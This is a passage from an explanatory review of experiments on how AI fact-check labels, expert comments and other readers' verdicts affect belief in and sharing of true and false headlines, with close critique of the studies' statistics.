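| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | no clear change | +11.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | no clear change | no clear change |
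| True | False | 4 | −12.8 | no clear change |
| False | False | 18 | no clear change | no clear change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

The 18 correct warnings had no clear effect on belief or sharing, but four incorrect warnings lowered belief in true headlines by almost 13 points. Perhaps the few readers who still believed the false headlines were the hardest to persuade, while more readers believed the true ones and could be swayed. The increase in belief after an "unsure" verdict is harder to explain, because a claim isn't more credible when a machine can't confirm it. Readers may have come to expect the word "false" and taken its absence as mild approval.

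Each clear effect in the table rests on two to four headlines, and the researchers had not planned this breakdown in advance. One unusual headline could account for much of any of these numbers, so we can be more confident in the directions of the effects than in their sizes.

### Readers who choose to look

A fact check can be placed behind a button so that readers who want help can open it. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people opened the checks for slightly more than half the headlines. Compared with people who left the check closed, those who opened it were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false, and 17 points less likely to believe a true headline that it had wrongly called false. They were also more willing to share headlines, by 29 to 39 points, whatever the verdict.

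These figures don't show that reading "false" makes people believe a claim, because people chose which checks to open. About 52% opened most of them, 37 out of 40 on average, while the rest averaged seven or eight. From these averages, the first group accounts for roughly five in six of the opened checks, and the second for about nine in ten of the unopened ones. The comparison between opened and unopened checks is therefore largely between two groups of people, and those who open fact-checks may simply believe and share more. People with positive attitudes toward AI were especially willing to share what they had checked.

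The researchers suggest that some people had made up their minds before they clicked the button and wanted to confirm their opinion or catch the AI in a mistake. The button did not improve discernment in the group as a whole.

### What web search has changed

ChatGPT 3.5 could not look anything up. The true headlines in the experiment were more recent than the false ones, so they may have been missing from the model's training data. DeVerna and colleagues call this the breaking news problem, and it may explain why the model so often gave uncertain answers about true headlines. Chatbots with web search now answer most straightforward questions about the same day's news correctly and rarely decline to answer.

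Search helps only if the model uses it well. In the later test of 15 models by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o scored much higher with search, but Google's Gemini models of early 2025 scored lower with it and almost never cited a page. Longer reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Where it raised scores, the average gain was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one Gemini model's score fell by 0.03. The test did not measure what readers do with the answers.

 

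*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) comes nearest to repeating the headline experiment with newer systems. In two experiments, 705 politically diverse Americans rated headlines and discussed them with live chatbots. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, largely whether or not the chatbot shared the reader's politics. ChatGPT 3.5 did not produce this benefit in 2023, but the two designs differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to search alone, since a conversation may persuade people better than a paragraph under a headline. Readers also moved toward the chatbot's verdict when it was incorrect or inconclusive, as readers in Lu and colleagues' 2022 experiments moved toward a wrong label, so the checks seem to have improved far more than readers' ability to spot a bad one.

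### What a missing label implies

A label on one post can change how people read the posts around it. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. MIT News reports that they ran two online experiments with 6,739 Americans, who saw true and false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Putting "Verified" tags on true stories removed this effect.

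The inference is not foolish. Let *b* be the share of posts that are false and *c* the share of false posts that get a warning, and suppose that no true post gets one. The chance that an unlabelled post is false is then

*b*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *bc*)

If half the posts are false and the checker labels 60% of those and no true ones, the share of unlabelled posts that are false is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%, so a reader is right to trust unlabelled posts more. If the checker catches only 10% of false posts, the share is 47%, barely below the 50% among all posts. The harm comes when readers think the checker catches 60% of false posts but it catches only 10%.

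In the 2019 study by Seo and colleagues, every fake headline carried a warning and no real one did, so a missing warning always meant the headline was real. Readers appear to have used this cue. With the fact-checkers' warning, they correctly identified more of the fake headlines (79%, up from 73%) and more of the real ones (45%, up from 40%).

Readers' beliefs about the AI also affect how they judge unlabelled news. When Seo and colleagues (2024) described their AI system as reliable, ratings of real, unlabelled news rose from 5.35 to 5.68 out of 7, while ratings of labelled fake news hardly changed. Describing a checker as reliable may therefore strengthen the implied truth effect, which is dangerous if the checker misses a lot of fake news.

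If a machine labels every post, readers can't misread a missing label, but a falsehood the machine misses may be labelled "likely true". The ChatGPT experiment gives little evidence of how much damage that would do, because ChatGPT never labelled a false headline as true.

### What a false flag costs

The tainted truth effect is the loss of belief in a true item after a mistaken warning about it. For example, belief fell by 12.75 points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false. The effect matters more on a real feed than in an experiment, because most posts on a real feed are true. The checker described earlier, which was 75% accurate on a feed with 5% false posts, flagged about 238 true posts in every 1,000. If each flag reduced belief as much as in the ChatGPT experiment, a person who read all 1,000 would stop believing about 30 true posts. This is a rough extrapolation from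 four political headlines.

Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, cite an experiment in which a general warning about misinformation lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Labels on specific posts reduced belief in false news more than the general warning did.

### A verdict or a percentage

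A platform with a score of 0.75 for a post can label it "false" or "75% likely to be false". Tang and colleagues compared these options with 537 Americans. Each person read one of six invented posts about health and rated it from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true). A simulated "AI assistant" then gave either a one-word verdict or a pie chart with percentages, and the person rated the post again.

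People moved toward the assistant's view in both versions. A "false" verdict shifted ratings by 3.4 points on average and moved 56% of readers from leaning true to leaning false. A "true" verdict shifted ratings by 1.8 points, probably because most of the posts already looked believable. Showing percentages did not significantly change how far people moved, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. People did find the version with percentages more informative and were more eager to use such a system again.

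It is less clear that readers take in the percentage. A higher percentage went with a bigger shift when the assistant's rating leaned toward "true", but not when it leaned toward "false", perhaps because readers took any score on that side to mean "false". The analysis seems to include all 537 people, though only some saw a percentage, which may have made the result less clear. Several participants found scores near the middle confusing, and one described 60% against 40% as almost even.

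The assistant always pointed to the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a percentage makes readers more careful when the assistant is likely to be wrong, which may be its main advantage. The percentages were also random numbers within a set range. A real score would need to be calibrated before readers could use it to judge when to be careful.

### The name on the label

Readers trust fact-checkers more than an algorithm, but the source of a warning affects their judgement less consistently. In the first experiment by Seo and colleagues in 2019, only the fact-checkers' warning helped readers. They answered correctly 55% of the time with the algorithm's warning, about the same as with no warning (56%). Adding that the algorithm was 97% accurate brought this to 57%, still no clear improvement.

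The researchers then repeated the study with 624 new people and removed the name of the news outlet from every headline. After this one change to the layout, the fact-checkers' warning made no significant difference either, so its earlier benefit is a weak basis for policy.

Other results conflict as well. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites a study in which labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms were equally good at reducing liberals' belief in false information. It also points out that studies measure effectiveness differently. Yaqub and colleagues' often-cited ranking of sources, for example, concerns sharing. Epstein and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers have an advantage simply because people already know them and can guess how accurate they are. If so, the gap may narrow as people get used to asking chatbots whether things are true.

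### Adding an explanation

An explanation could help readers decide when to believe a label. In their second experiment, Seo and colleagues put a small bar chart under the algorithm's warning, with scores for the reliability of the source, the text and the picture. They measured sensitivity, written *d′*, which is similar to truth discernment:

*d′* = *z*(share of fake headlines called fake) − *z*(share of real headlines called fake)

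Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who called 84% of the fake headlines fake, and 50% of the real ones, would score about 1, and a reader who guessed would score 0. Average sensitivity was 1.20 with no warning, 1.26 with the plain algorithm warning and 1.41 with the chart. The difference between the chart and no warning was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it disappeared once the warnings were removed. Readers trusted the chart less than the fact-checkers' warning, even though the chart had helped them more.

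Epstein and colleagues tested explanations of how the labelling system worked, not why it had flagged a particular post. They asked 1,473 Americans how likely they were to share 20 headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6. For some, the false headlines carried labels attributed to a system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary people. Others saw the same labels with a standard description of how the system worked. Without labels, people rated true headlines 0.27 points higher than false ones. The plain label widened this gap by 0.14 points and the explained label by 0.22. Both gains were clear, but the difference between them could be due to chance, and the explanation did not raise trust.

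The study's imaginary system was always right, so blind obedience and good judgement would have produced the same score. An explanation that makes people follow a label more closely helps in that setting but does harm wherever the label is wrong. Some participants who had seen labels also said afterwards that they had not, even though they were taking a survey rather than scrolling on a phone.

Explanations can also backfire. In the 2024 experiments by Seo and colleagues, bar charts lowered trust in the AI system every time. When the charts showed how credible each part of a fake story was, readers in the first experiment became more doubtful of real news, perhaps because they applied the same criteria to unlabelled stories and suspected that the AI had missed some fake ones. Red charts showing how false each part was worked better in the second experiment. Fake news received an average rating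 of 2.89 out of 7 with these charts, compared with 3.17 with the label alone.

Barman and Colan (2023), in *Does Explanation Matter?*, found the opposite pattern for trust. They showed 348 Americans false headlines about COVID-19 with a fact-checker's warning, and some of the warnings also explained why the claim was false. People trusted the explained warnings more, yet they rated the headlines with those warnings as slightly more accurate than the ones with a bare warning. That small difference may exist because the two kinds of warning appeared on different headlines. Across all these experiments, how much people say they trust a label is a poor guide to how well it works.

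### Labelling, debunking and nudging

A platform could also debunk a claim by giving the facts that refute it, or nudge readers to think about its accuracy without telling them whether it is true. *Label, Debunk, or Nudge?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI versions of labelling, debunking and nudging on health misinformation. Labelling and debunking made people think about the information, and reduced its credibility, to similar degrees, whether or not they enjoyed thinking hard. Nudging worked better on people with a strong need for control, apparently because it left them feeling that the decision was theirs.

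The study had only 123 participants, too few to show that a two-word label works as well as a full rebuttal. Even if they were split into just three groups of about 41, a comparison of two groups would miss a true difference of d = 0.3 roughly three times in four. A rebuttal could therefore be noticeably better or worse than a label. If the two do work equally well, platforms could use labels alone and avoid both the work of writing rebuttals and the extra errors that longer answers bring.

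## What changes when readers see earlier readers' verdicts

Earlier readers' verdicts under the lemon-water post could strengthen or weaken the effect of its AI label. If the label sways the first few readers, their verdicts may sway the next few in the same direction, and a small initial effect could grow. But if later readers see that several people disagreed with the label, they may stop trusting it and follow the crowd. Lu and colleagues considered both possibilities in 2022 and ran two preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their main measures before collecting the data.

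### One participant, ten stories

The first experiment recruited 538 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each person judged ten short stories about COVID-19, drawn from a set of 40, and knew that half the set was fake. Participants earned $1.20, plus five cents for each correct final verdict if more than 60% were correct.

Suppose one of the stories claims that drinking hot water kills the coronavirus. A participant with no AI label goes through five steps:

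1. She reads the story.
2. She calls it real or fake, and rates her confidence from 1 to 7.
3. She sees the verdicts of everyone who judged the story before her, oldest first, each next to an avatar that the person chose.
4. She gives a final verdict, which may differ from her first one, and rates her confidence again.
5. She says how likely she would be to share the story, from 0% to 100%.

Her final verdict then joins the list that the next person sees. Her first verdict stays hidden, like the marble in the urn game.

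This participant belongs to the control group. An early-label group saw the AI's verdict with the story in step 1, and a late-label group saw it in step 3, next to the other readers' verdicts. The early label resembles one that a platform attaches to a post, while the late label is more like a browser add-on that someone consults after forming an opinion. Both groups saw verdicts from the same naive Bayes model, which was right on 15 of the 20 real stories and 15 of the 20 fake ones. The researchers did not tell participants which verdicts were wrong.

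Each story went through four separate sequences of readers in each group, for a total of 480 sequences, most with eleven readers. Everyone in a sequence belonged to the same group, so a participant in the early-label group saw verdicts from people who had also seen the label early. The label could therefore influence her both directly and through those verdicts. The experiment measures the two effects together, as they would occur on a platform.

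### Readers moved towards the AI

The early and late labels both raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with no clear difference between them in either case. When the verdict was correct, the effect size was 0.17 for the early label and 0.15 for the late one. If readers are right about 60% of the time, these correspond to gains of 7 or 8 percentage points.

These readers had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Lu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026 and estimated that people's private impressions were 51.5% accurate, barely better than chance. A model that is right 75% of the time can help such readers a lot, but they are poorly equipped to notice its mistakes. People who know more about a subject might respond differently.

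The 2026 reanalysis also gives figures for the majority verdict in full sequences:

| Group | Majority right when the AI was right | Majority right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No label | about 54% | about 54% |
| Early label | 71% | 33% |
| Late label | 71% | 38% |

With the early label, the majority was right in 85 of 120 sequences when the AI was right, but in only 13 of 40 when it was wrong. Across all stories, labelled crowds were right about 62% of the time, compared with about 54% for unlabelled ones. With 160 sequences in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The labelled crowds also fell well short of the 75% they would have reached by copying the AI every time.

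To see whether the effect grew as more readers judged a story, Lu and colleagues calculated the majority verdict of the first reader, then of the first two, and so on up to eleven. The gap between labelled and unlabelled crowds neither widened nor narrowed. In these sequences, other readers' verdicts neither amplified the label's small effect nor eliminated it.

One reason may be that the readers had little knowledge to pool. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 51.5% of the time, their majority is right about 54% of the time, roughly the same as the crowds without labels. A sequence of eleven readers is also short compared with the comments under a popular post.

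The published test for full sequences shows a clear benefit when the AI was right (p = 0.006). But it seems to include about 480 sequences, and the AI was right in only 360 of them, so the exact p-value is doubtful.

### Who changes their mind

The early and late labels had similar effects on final verdicts but seem to have worked differently. The early label shaped first impressions. In step 2, people who saw it were more likely to agree with the AI than people in the control group (d = 0.24) or the late-label group, who had not yet seen their label (d = 0.26). They were also more confident that the AI was right.

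The late label worked by changing minds. Lu and colleagues divided the final verdicts into four cases, according to whether the reader's first verdict and the majority of earlier readers agreed with the AI:

| Reader's first verdict | Earlier readers' majority | What the label did to the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI | Same as the AI | No clear effect |
| Same as the AI | Different from the AI | No clear effect |
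| Different from the AI | Same as the AI | The late label made switching to the AI's verdict more likely |
| Different from the AI | Different from the AI | Both labels made switching more likely, the late label more so |

A label that agreed with the reader had almost no effect. It did not make her more confident or help her hold her position when the majority disagreed, even when she and the AI were both right. This is disappointing because a platform would especially want to help a reader who has judged a story correctly but faces a mistaken majority. The researchers suggest that this may partly explain why the effect of correct labels did not grow as the sequences got longer.

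A wrong label shown late made readers whose first verdict was correct significantly more likely to switch to the wrong answer, even when most earlier readers were also correct.

The researchers suspect that people take the AI's disagreement as a sign that it knows something they don't. Readers' first impressions in this experiment were so poor that switching to the AI's answer was usually the better choice. But one in four of the AI's verdicts was wrong, and readers had no way to tell which. Seeing other readers' verdicts apparently didn't help.

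The four-case comparison makes the early label look weaker than it was. People who disagreed with the label in step 2 had already seen it, so they were probably the most stubborn or best-informed members of their group. More persuadable members had agreed with the AI in their first verdict. The late-label group had not been sorted in this way before step 3. The breakdown was also exploratory, so it is better for suggesting how the labels work than for proving it.

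### What readers remember a week later

When a label appears may matter more for memory than for a reader's immediate verdict. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some people saw a correct "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some with the headline, and others just after rating the headline's accuracy. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

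Tags shown after the headline cut later mistakes by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown with it. Tags shown before it increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think a tag shown after readers guess acts as feedback, which people remember better, especially when it surprises them.

This doesn't contradict the COVID-19 experiment, which measured verdicts moments after readers saw the label. Early and late labels could lead to the same immediate verdict but different memories a week later. The tags in the headline experiments were always correct. If feedback makes a tag's effect last, an AI's mistaken flag might have a lasting effect too, but neither study tested that.

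A platform would also struggle to reproduce the conditions that favour a late label. Participants in both studies had to commit to a judgement before seeing the label, which people scrolling through a feed rarely do. Brashier and colleagues acknowledge that feedback would have less to correct if the first impression were weaker.

### Sharing barely moved

The label had no statistically significant effect on how willing people were to share real or fake stories. The table shows the average change from the control group in the first experiment, in percentage points:

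| AI verdict | Story | Early label | Late label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Real | +1.42 | +1.05 |
| Right | Fake | −1.00 | −3.09 |
| Wrong | Real | −4.35 | −6.42 |
| Wrong | Fake | +2.37 | +3.55 |

All eight changes go in the direction of the AI's verdict, which hints at a small effect rather than none. But the changes aren't independent, because both labels are compared with the same control group, and the biggest ones come from the stories the AI got wrong, which made up only a quarter of the data. The results suggest that a large effect on sharing is unlikely, but they can't rule out an effect of a few points.

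Lu and colleagues also estimated how far each story would have travelled. In a simulation, a reader who reported a 40% chance of sharing passed the story on 40% of the time, and the story stopped at the first person who didn't. The number of people who passed it on before then was its depth. The researchers ran this 1,000 times for each sequence and took the average. If the readers' chances of sharing are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, the average approaches

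expected depth = *p*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + …

If all eleven readers have a 50% chance of sharing, the expected depth is about 1. Raising every reader's chance to 53% increases the expected depth to about 1.13. The first few readers account for most of this depth, since later readers see the story only if the earlier ones share it.

None of the changes in depth was statistically significant. With a correct label, real stories went 0.26 to 0.28 readers further. Fake stories went 0.06 readers less far with the late label but 0.20 further with the early one, which is the opposite of what a platform would want. With a wrong label, the changes ranged from −0.11 to +0.12 readers.

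The simulation is only a rough guide to how posts spread on a platform. A real post goes to many people at once, so one person who declines to share it doesn't stop it. Readers in the experiment also saw the verdicts of everyone before them, including people who would have ended the simulated story's spread by not sharing it. The null result for willingness to share is therefore more useful than the simulation, though it also relies on what people said they would do.

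### The same stories with pictures, and with readers alone

The second experiment had 1,098 new participants and the same 40 stories, now with pictures. This time the researchers didn't tell participants what proportion of the stories was fake. They assigned 622 people to see earlier readers' verdicts, as before, and 476 to judge alone. They divided both sets into the same three groups: no label, early label and late label. People who judged alone with a late label could change their verdict after seeing it.

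The belief results also held among people who saw others' verdicts. Correct labels raised individual accuracy, majority accuracy and truth discernment, while wrong labels lowered them, and timing again made no clear difference. The earlier result therefore did not depend on people knowing that half the stories were fake.

The one new finding about sharing was that the late label increased sharing discernment when the AI was right (p = 0.015). A correct early label did not increase it significantly, and wrong labels had no significant effect at either time. Lu and colleagues conclude that a correct label improves sharing discernment only if people have first judged the story for themselves.

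The data don't support the claim that only the late label helped very well. Compared with the control group, people who saw the early label were 2.25 points more willing to share real stories and 1.52 points less willing to share fake ones, which widened the gap between the two by about 3.8 points. People who saw the late label were 0.78 points more willing to share real stories and 3.78 points less willing to share fake ones, which widened the gap by about 4.6 points. The effect sizes are also close, at 0.21 for the early label (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.41) and 0.29 for the late one (0.10 to 0.49). The early label's effect just misses the usual threshold for significance and the late label's clears it, but the difference between them is small and could easily be chance. Delaying labels on a real platform because of this result would be a mistake.

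### Does company make the label stronger?

Lu and colleagues' boldest claim, made in their summary, is that an early label affects the detection and spread of misinformation more when people see others' verdicts than when they don't. If that is right, experiments on people reading alone underestimate how much labels affect readers on social media.

The table compares the effect sizes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive effect when the AI was wrong means the label did harm. The last column gives the share of resamples (explained below) in which the effect was larger when readers saw earlier readers' verdicts.

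| Label | AI verdict | Measure | Effect when alone | Effect in company | Larger in company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Right | Accuracy | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.34) | 68% |
| Early | Right | Truth discernment | 0.61 (0.38 to 0.84) | 0.70 (0.50 to 0.90) | 72% |
| Early | Right | Sharing discernment | 0.18 (−0.05 to 0.39) | 0.21 (−0.01 to 0.41) | 58% |
| Early | Wrong | Accuracy | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.41) | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 59% |
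| Early | Wrong | Truth discernment | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.55) | 0.69 (0.40 to 0.98) | 98% |
| Early | Wrong | Sharing discernment | 0.02 (−0.29 to 0.32) | 0.17 (−0.10 to 0.43) | 76% |
| Late | Right | Accuracy | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.32) | 5% |
| Late | Right | Truth discernment | 0.84 (0.58 to 1.10) | 0.57 (0.37 to 0.77) | 5% |
| Late | Right | Sharing discernment | 0.16 (−0.08 to 0.39) | 0.29 (0.10 to 0.49) | 80% |
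| Late | Wrong | Accuracy | 0.42 (0.26 to 0.59) | 0.33 (0.20 to 0.47) | 21% |
| Late | Wrong | Truth discernment | 0.44 (0.08 to 0.80) | 0.57 (0.30 to 0.88) | 72% |
| Late | Wrong | Sharing discernment | 0.26 (−0.10 to 0.58) | 0.13 (−0.14 to 0.39) | 28% |

All six early-label effects are larger when readers see earlier readers' verdicts. The changes in the late-label effects are mixed, and the late label seems to improve accuracy less. But most of the intervals overlap widely, so the paper's p < 0.001 for all twelve differences is surprising.

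The way the researchers calculated those p-values explains this. They used bootstrapping, which makes a new dataset by drawing at random, with replacement, from the data already collected. Repeating this many times shows how much a result might have varied with different participants. The researchers made 1,000 of these datasets, calculated the effect for participants alone and in company in each, and then ran a paired t-test on the 1,000 pairs of effects.

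That test wrongly treats each resample as a new experiment. All 1,000 come from the same participants, so drawing more adds no information about anyone else.

In the first row of the table, the two effects differ by 0.03. The widths of the confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.056 for that difference, so it is about half a standard error from zero and far from significant. The t-test divides 0.056 by the square root of 1,000, the number of resamples, and gets about 0.0018, which makes the same difference appear to be 17 standard errors from zero. With the same people and the same answers, it would have been fewer than two standard errors from zero with 10 resamples and about 170 with 100,000.

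Ecologists face a similar problem with computer simulations. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues describe a model of life on rocky reefs in which about 24,000 runs produced a tiny p-value for a change that the modellers thought had little effect. Because researchers can choose the p-value by adding more runs, White and colleagues recommend looking at the size of the difference instead.

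The last column of the table is a better guide than the p-values, because extra resamples make it more precise without pushing it towards 0% or 100%. It shows one clear gap, which occurs when the early label was wrong. The wrong label reduced truth discernment by 0.25 for people judging alone and by 0.69 for people who saw earlier readers' verdicts, and the second effect was larger in 98% of resamples. That corresponds to an ordinary p-value of about 0.04. With twelve comparisons, one result like this is not very surprising even if seeing others' verdicts makes no difference.

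The scores behind that gap are also noisy. Each participant saw ten stories, and the AI was wrong about two or three of them on average. A participant's truth discernment on the stories the AI got wrong could therefore depend on one real story and one fake one. The test for participants who saw earlier readers' verdicts included only 319 of the 622, presumably because the others had not seen both a real and a fake story that the AI got wrong.

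### The control groups

An effect size compares labelled readers with unlabelled ones, so it can grow because the unlabelled readers did worse. Lu and colleagues point out that this is mainly what happened. Readers given an early label did about as well whether or not they saw earlier readers' verdicts. On the stories that the AI judged correctly, readers without a label did worse when they saw those verdicts.

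Suppose that without a label, readers are right 62% of the time alone and 58% when they see earlier readers' verdicts, and that a correct label brings both groups to 70%. The label's effect is 8 points for the first group and 12 for the second, but both end up equally well informed. The researchers suggest that the label makes up for the damage done by other people's mistaken verdicts. This would still be useful on a platform, but it is different from a crowd amplifying the label's effect.

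This explanation fits less well when the AI was wrong. On those stories, the label did more harm when readers saw earlier verdicts, yet labelled readers did about equally well with or without them. Unlabelled readers must therefore have done better when they saw the verdicts. Seeing them would then have hurt unlabelled readers on the stories the AI got right and helped them on the stories it got wrong, even though they didn't know which were which. Chance differences between the groups, or between the sets of 30 and 10 stories, could produce that pattern.

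Other research does not suggest that seeing earlier readers' verdicts is harmful in general. In *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation*, Stein, Frey and van de Rijt (2023) had 4,000 people in 80 politically mixed communities rate messages one after another. In well-mixed communities, seeing earlier ratings helped people classify both true and false messages, though under some conditions the crowd's influence on false messages backfired. The result may depend on how much the early raters know, since ratings from readers who are right 51.5% of the time give later readers little information.

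So the label's effect on belief survives when people can see one another's verdicts, but these experiments don't establish that it gets bigger.

### Judgements that lean on one another

The main results on accuracy have a related problem, because the researchers' tests treated each verdict as an independent observation. In the first experiment, for example, they counted 3,961 separate verdicts on the stories that the AI judged correctly. But each person gave about ten verdicts, and someone who is gullible about one story is probably gullible about the next. Verdicts in the same sequence are also linked, because the study was designed to let people influence one another.

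Linked verdicts contain less information than independent ones. If each sequence has *m* verdicts and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of verdicts is roughly

total verdicts / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The published tests overstate the certainty of the results, by an amount that depends on how strongly people followed one another. Each sequence has eleven verdicts. If the correlation between verdicts in the same sequence were 0.1, the 3,961 verdicts would provide about as much information as 1,980 independent ones. The published test statistic (F = 11.79) would then fall to about 5.9, which is still convincing (p ≈ 0.003). If the correlation were 0.3, the statistic would fall to about 2.9, and the result would be borderline.

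There are still two reasons to believe the basic finding. It appeared again with new participants, and it remained when the 2026 reanalysis by Lu and colleagues accounted for links between verdicts in the same sequence and on the same story. In that reanalysis, the estimated effect of the AI's verdict on readers was more than four standard errors from zero. Brashier and colleagues' original analysis similarly treated ratings from the same person, and ratings of the same headline, as related.

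The small number of stories is harder to fix. Both experiments' findings about wrong labels come from the same ten stories, five real and five fake. In the reanalysis, the share of crowds or readers who agreed with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the story. The second experiment shows that the harm recurs with new people, but not whether it would recur with new stories.

All the stories were about COVID-19, and Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that found people more open to an AI's advice on new and changing subjects. Readers might defend their first verdict more firmly on a subject they have argued about for years. They might also give more weight to verdicts from friends than to those from the strangers in these experiments, who appeared as avatars and gave one-word verdicts without reasons.

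## How AI labels compete with expert opinions and with likes

In the 2022 experiments, none of the earlier readers listed claimed to know more than the others, but real comment threads often include someone who does. For example, a commenter with an icon showing that she works in medicine might call the lemon-water post real, while the AI label still reads "likely false" and the post still has its 2,300 likes.

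In 2025, Lu and colleagues published three preregistered experiments on readers who see both an AI's verdict and an expert's. Several other teams have tested the effect of likes, and their results seem to conflict.

### One expert in every thread

Lu and colleagues used 40 short headlines about health, half of them true. In a pilot study, people judging alone were right 50% to 60% of the time on most headlines, so other opinions could sway many judgments.

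The researchers built the threads in two phases. First, ordinary participants judged headlines in sequence, each seeing the verdicts of those before them. One of the two groups also saw an AI label. The researchers then kept the first three, five or seven verdicts of each sequence, made two copies, and ended one with an invented "expert" verdict that was right and the other with one that was wrong.

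In the second phase, new participants saw a headline, the ordinary readers' verdicts and one expert's verdict, marked with a graduation-cap icon. Those in the AI group also saw the AI's verdict, as had the ordinary readers in their threads. Everyone then called the headline real or fake and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to share it. Each person judged 16 of these headlines. The researchers mixed in eight decoys with varying numbers of experts so that participants wouldn't notice that the other 16 each had exactly one.

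### When the AI is always right

In the first experiment, the researchers told 201 participants that the graduation cap marked someone who claimed health expertise. In the second, they told 208 new participants that the experts were researchers whose health-related degrees the team had verified. The AI was right about every headline in both experiments, but participants didn't know this. The table shows the label's effect sizes (Cohen's d), all statistically significant.

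| Expert | Accuracy | Truth discernment | Sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-claimed | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| Verified | 0.38 | 1.15 | 0.32 |

Readers still followed the label when an expert was present, even a verified one. The label's effect on sharing was less consistent. In the first experiment, it made people more willing to share true headlines, with no clear change for false ones. In the second, it made them less willing to share false headlines and had no clear effect on true ones.

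The label helped more when the expert disagreed with it. Its effect on truth discernment was 0.66 when the two agreed and 0.97 when they disagreed in the first experiment, and 0.68 and 1.01 in the second. An expert who disagreed with this AI was always wrong, so readers without the label had only bad advice in those cases, which left the label more room to help. The published p-values for the gap come from the same faulty use of bootstrapping as in the 2022 paper, and the confidence intervals in the first experiment overlap (0.44 to 0.94 and 0.73 to 1.22). But the gap appeared again with new participants, which is better evidence than the p-values.

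### When the AI makes mistakes

A perfect AI shows the most a label could achieve, but Lu and colleagues' third experiment used two imperfect models and self-claimed experts. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 80% of the headlines and a naive Bayes classifier on 55%. The 373 participants saw labels from one of these models or no AI labels, and they were not told how accurate the model was. In this table, a minus sign means the label made readers do worse.

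| AI | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Truth discernment, AI right | Truth discernment, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | 0.23 | −0.41 | 0.73 | −0.76 |
| 55% accurate | 0.29 | −0.46 | 0.86 | −1.09 |

Readers followed the poor model at least as closely as the good one. They got no feedback during the task, so they could hardly have learned which model they had. People who use the same labeling system for months might do better, but only if they find out which posts were true.

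Each wrong verdict did more damage than a right one did good. The overall effect on accuracy is roughly the average of the two, weighted by how often the AI was right:

80% accurate AI: 0.80 × 0.23 − 0.20 × 0.41 = 0.10

55% accurate AI: 0.55 × 0.29 − 0.45 × 0.46 = −0.05

The first result matches the overall effect that Lu and colleagues report, which was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The second is a slight loss. With effects of this size, an AI would have to be right about 61% to 64% of the time to leave readers no worse off. That threshold applies when half the headlines are false and most readers are guessing. Readers who know the subject would need a more accurate AI for its labels to help them.

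Neither AI clearly changed how willing people were to share headlines overall, but when the more accurate AI labeled a true headline as false, people became less willing to share it (d = 0.27).

One sharing result looks like a misprint. Lu and colleagues report that correct verdicts from the 55% accurate AI raised sharing discernment by d = 0.86, t(371) = 6.78, the same two numbers they give just before for truth discernment. The next largest effect on sharing in the three experiments is 0.49. It would also be strange for correct verdicts from the weaker model to have such a large effect when those from the stronger model had no clear effect on sharing.

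The overall result for sharing supports the same conclusion. Wrong verdicts by the 55% accurate AI lowered sharing discernment by 0.30. If right verdicts had raised it by 0.86, the average gain would have been about 0.3, which a study of this size would probably have detected. Another suspicious repetition is that t = 3.37 appears beside two different sharing effects in the first experiment. A copying error is the most likely explanation, and the true size of the effect is unknown.

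### How the AI outweighed the expert

To compare the two influences, Lu and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds that a reader's verdict is right. In the third experiment, the result was

log odds of being right = 0.08 + 0.31 × *E* + 0.60 × *R* − 1.02 × *W*

Here *E* is 1 if the expert is right, *R* is 1 if the reader sees a correct AI verdict, and *W* is 1 if the reader sees a wrong one. Otherwise each is 0. When the expert is wrong and the reader sees no AI verdict, the reader's log odds of being right are 0.08, which is a 52% chance. The table converts the results of all three regressions into percentages.

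| What the reader saw | Experiment 1 (self-claimed expert) | Experiment 2 (verified expert) | Experiment 3 (self-claimed expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, expert wrong | 48% | 45% | 52% |
| No AI, expert right | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| AI right, expert wrong | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| AI right, expert right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| AI wrong, expert wrong | – | – | 28% |
| AI wrong, expert right | – | – | 35% |

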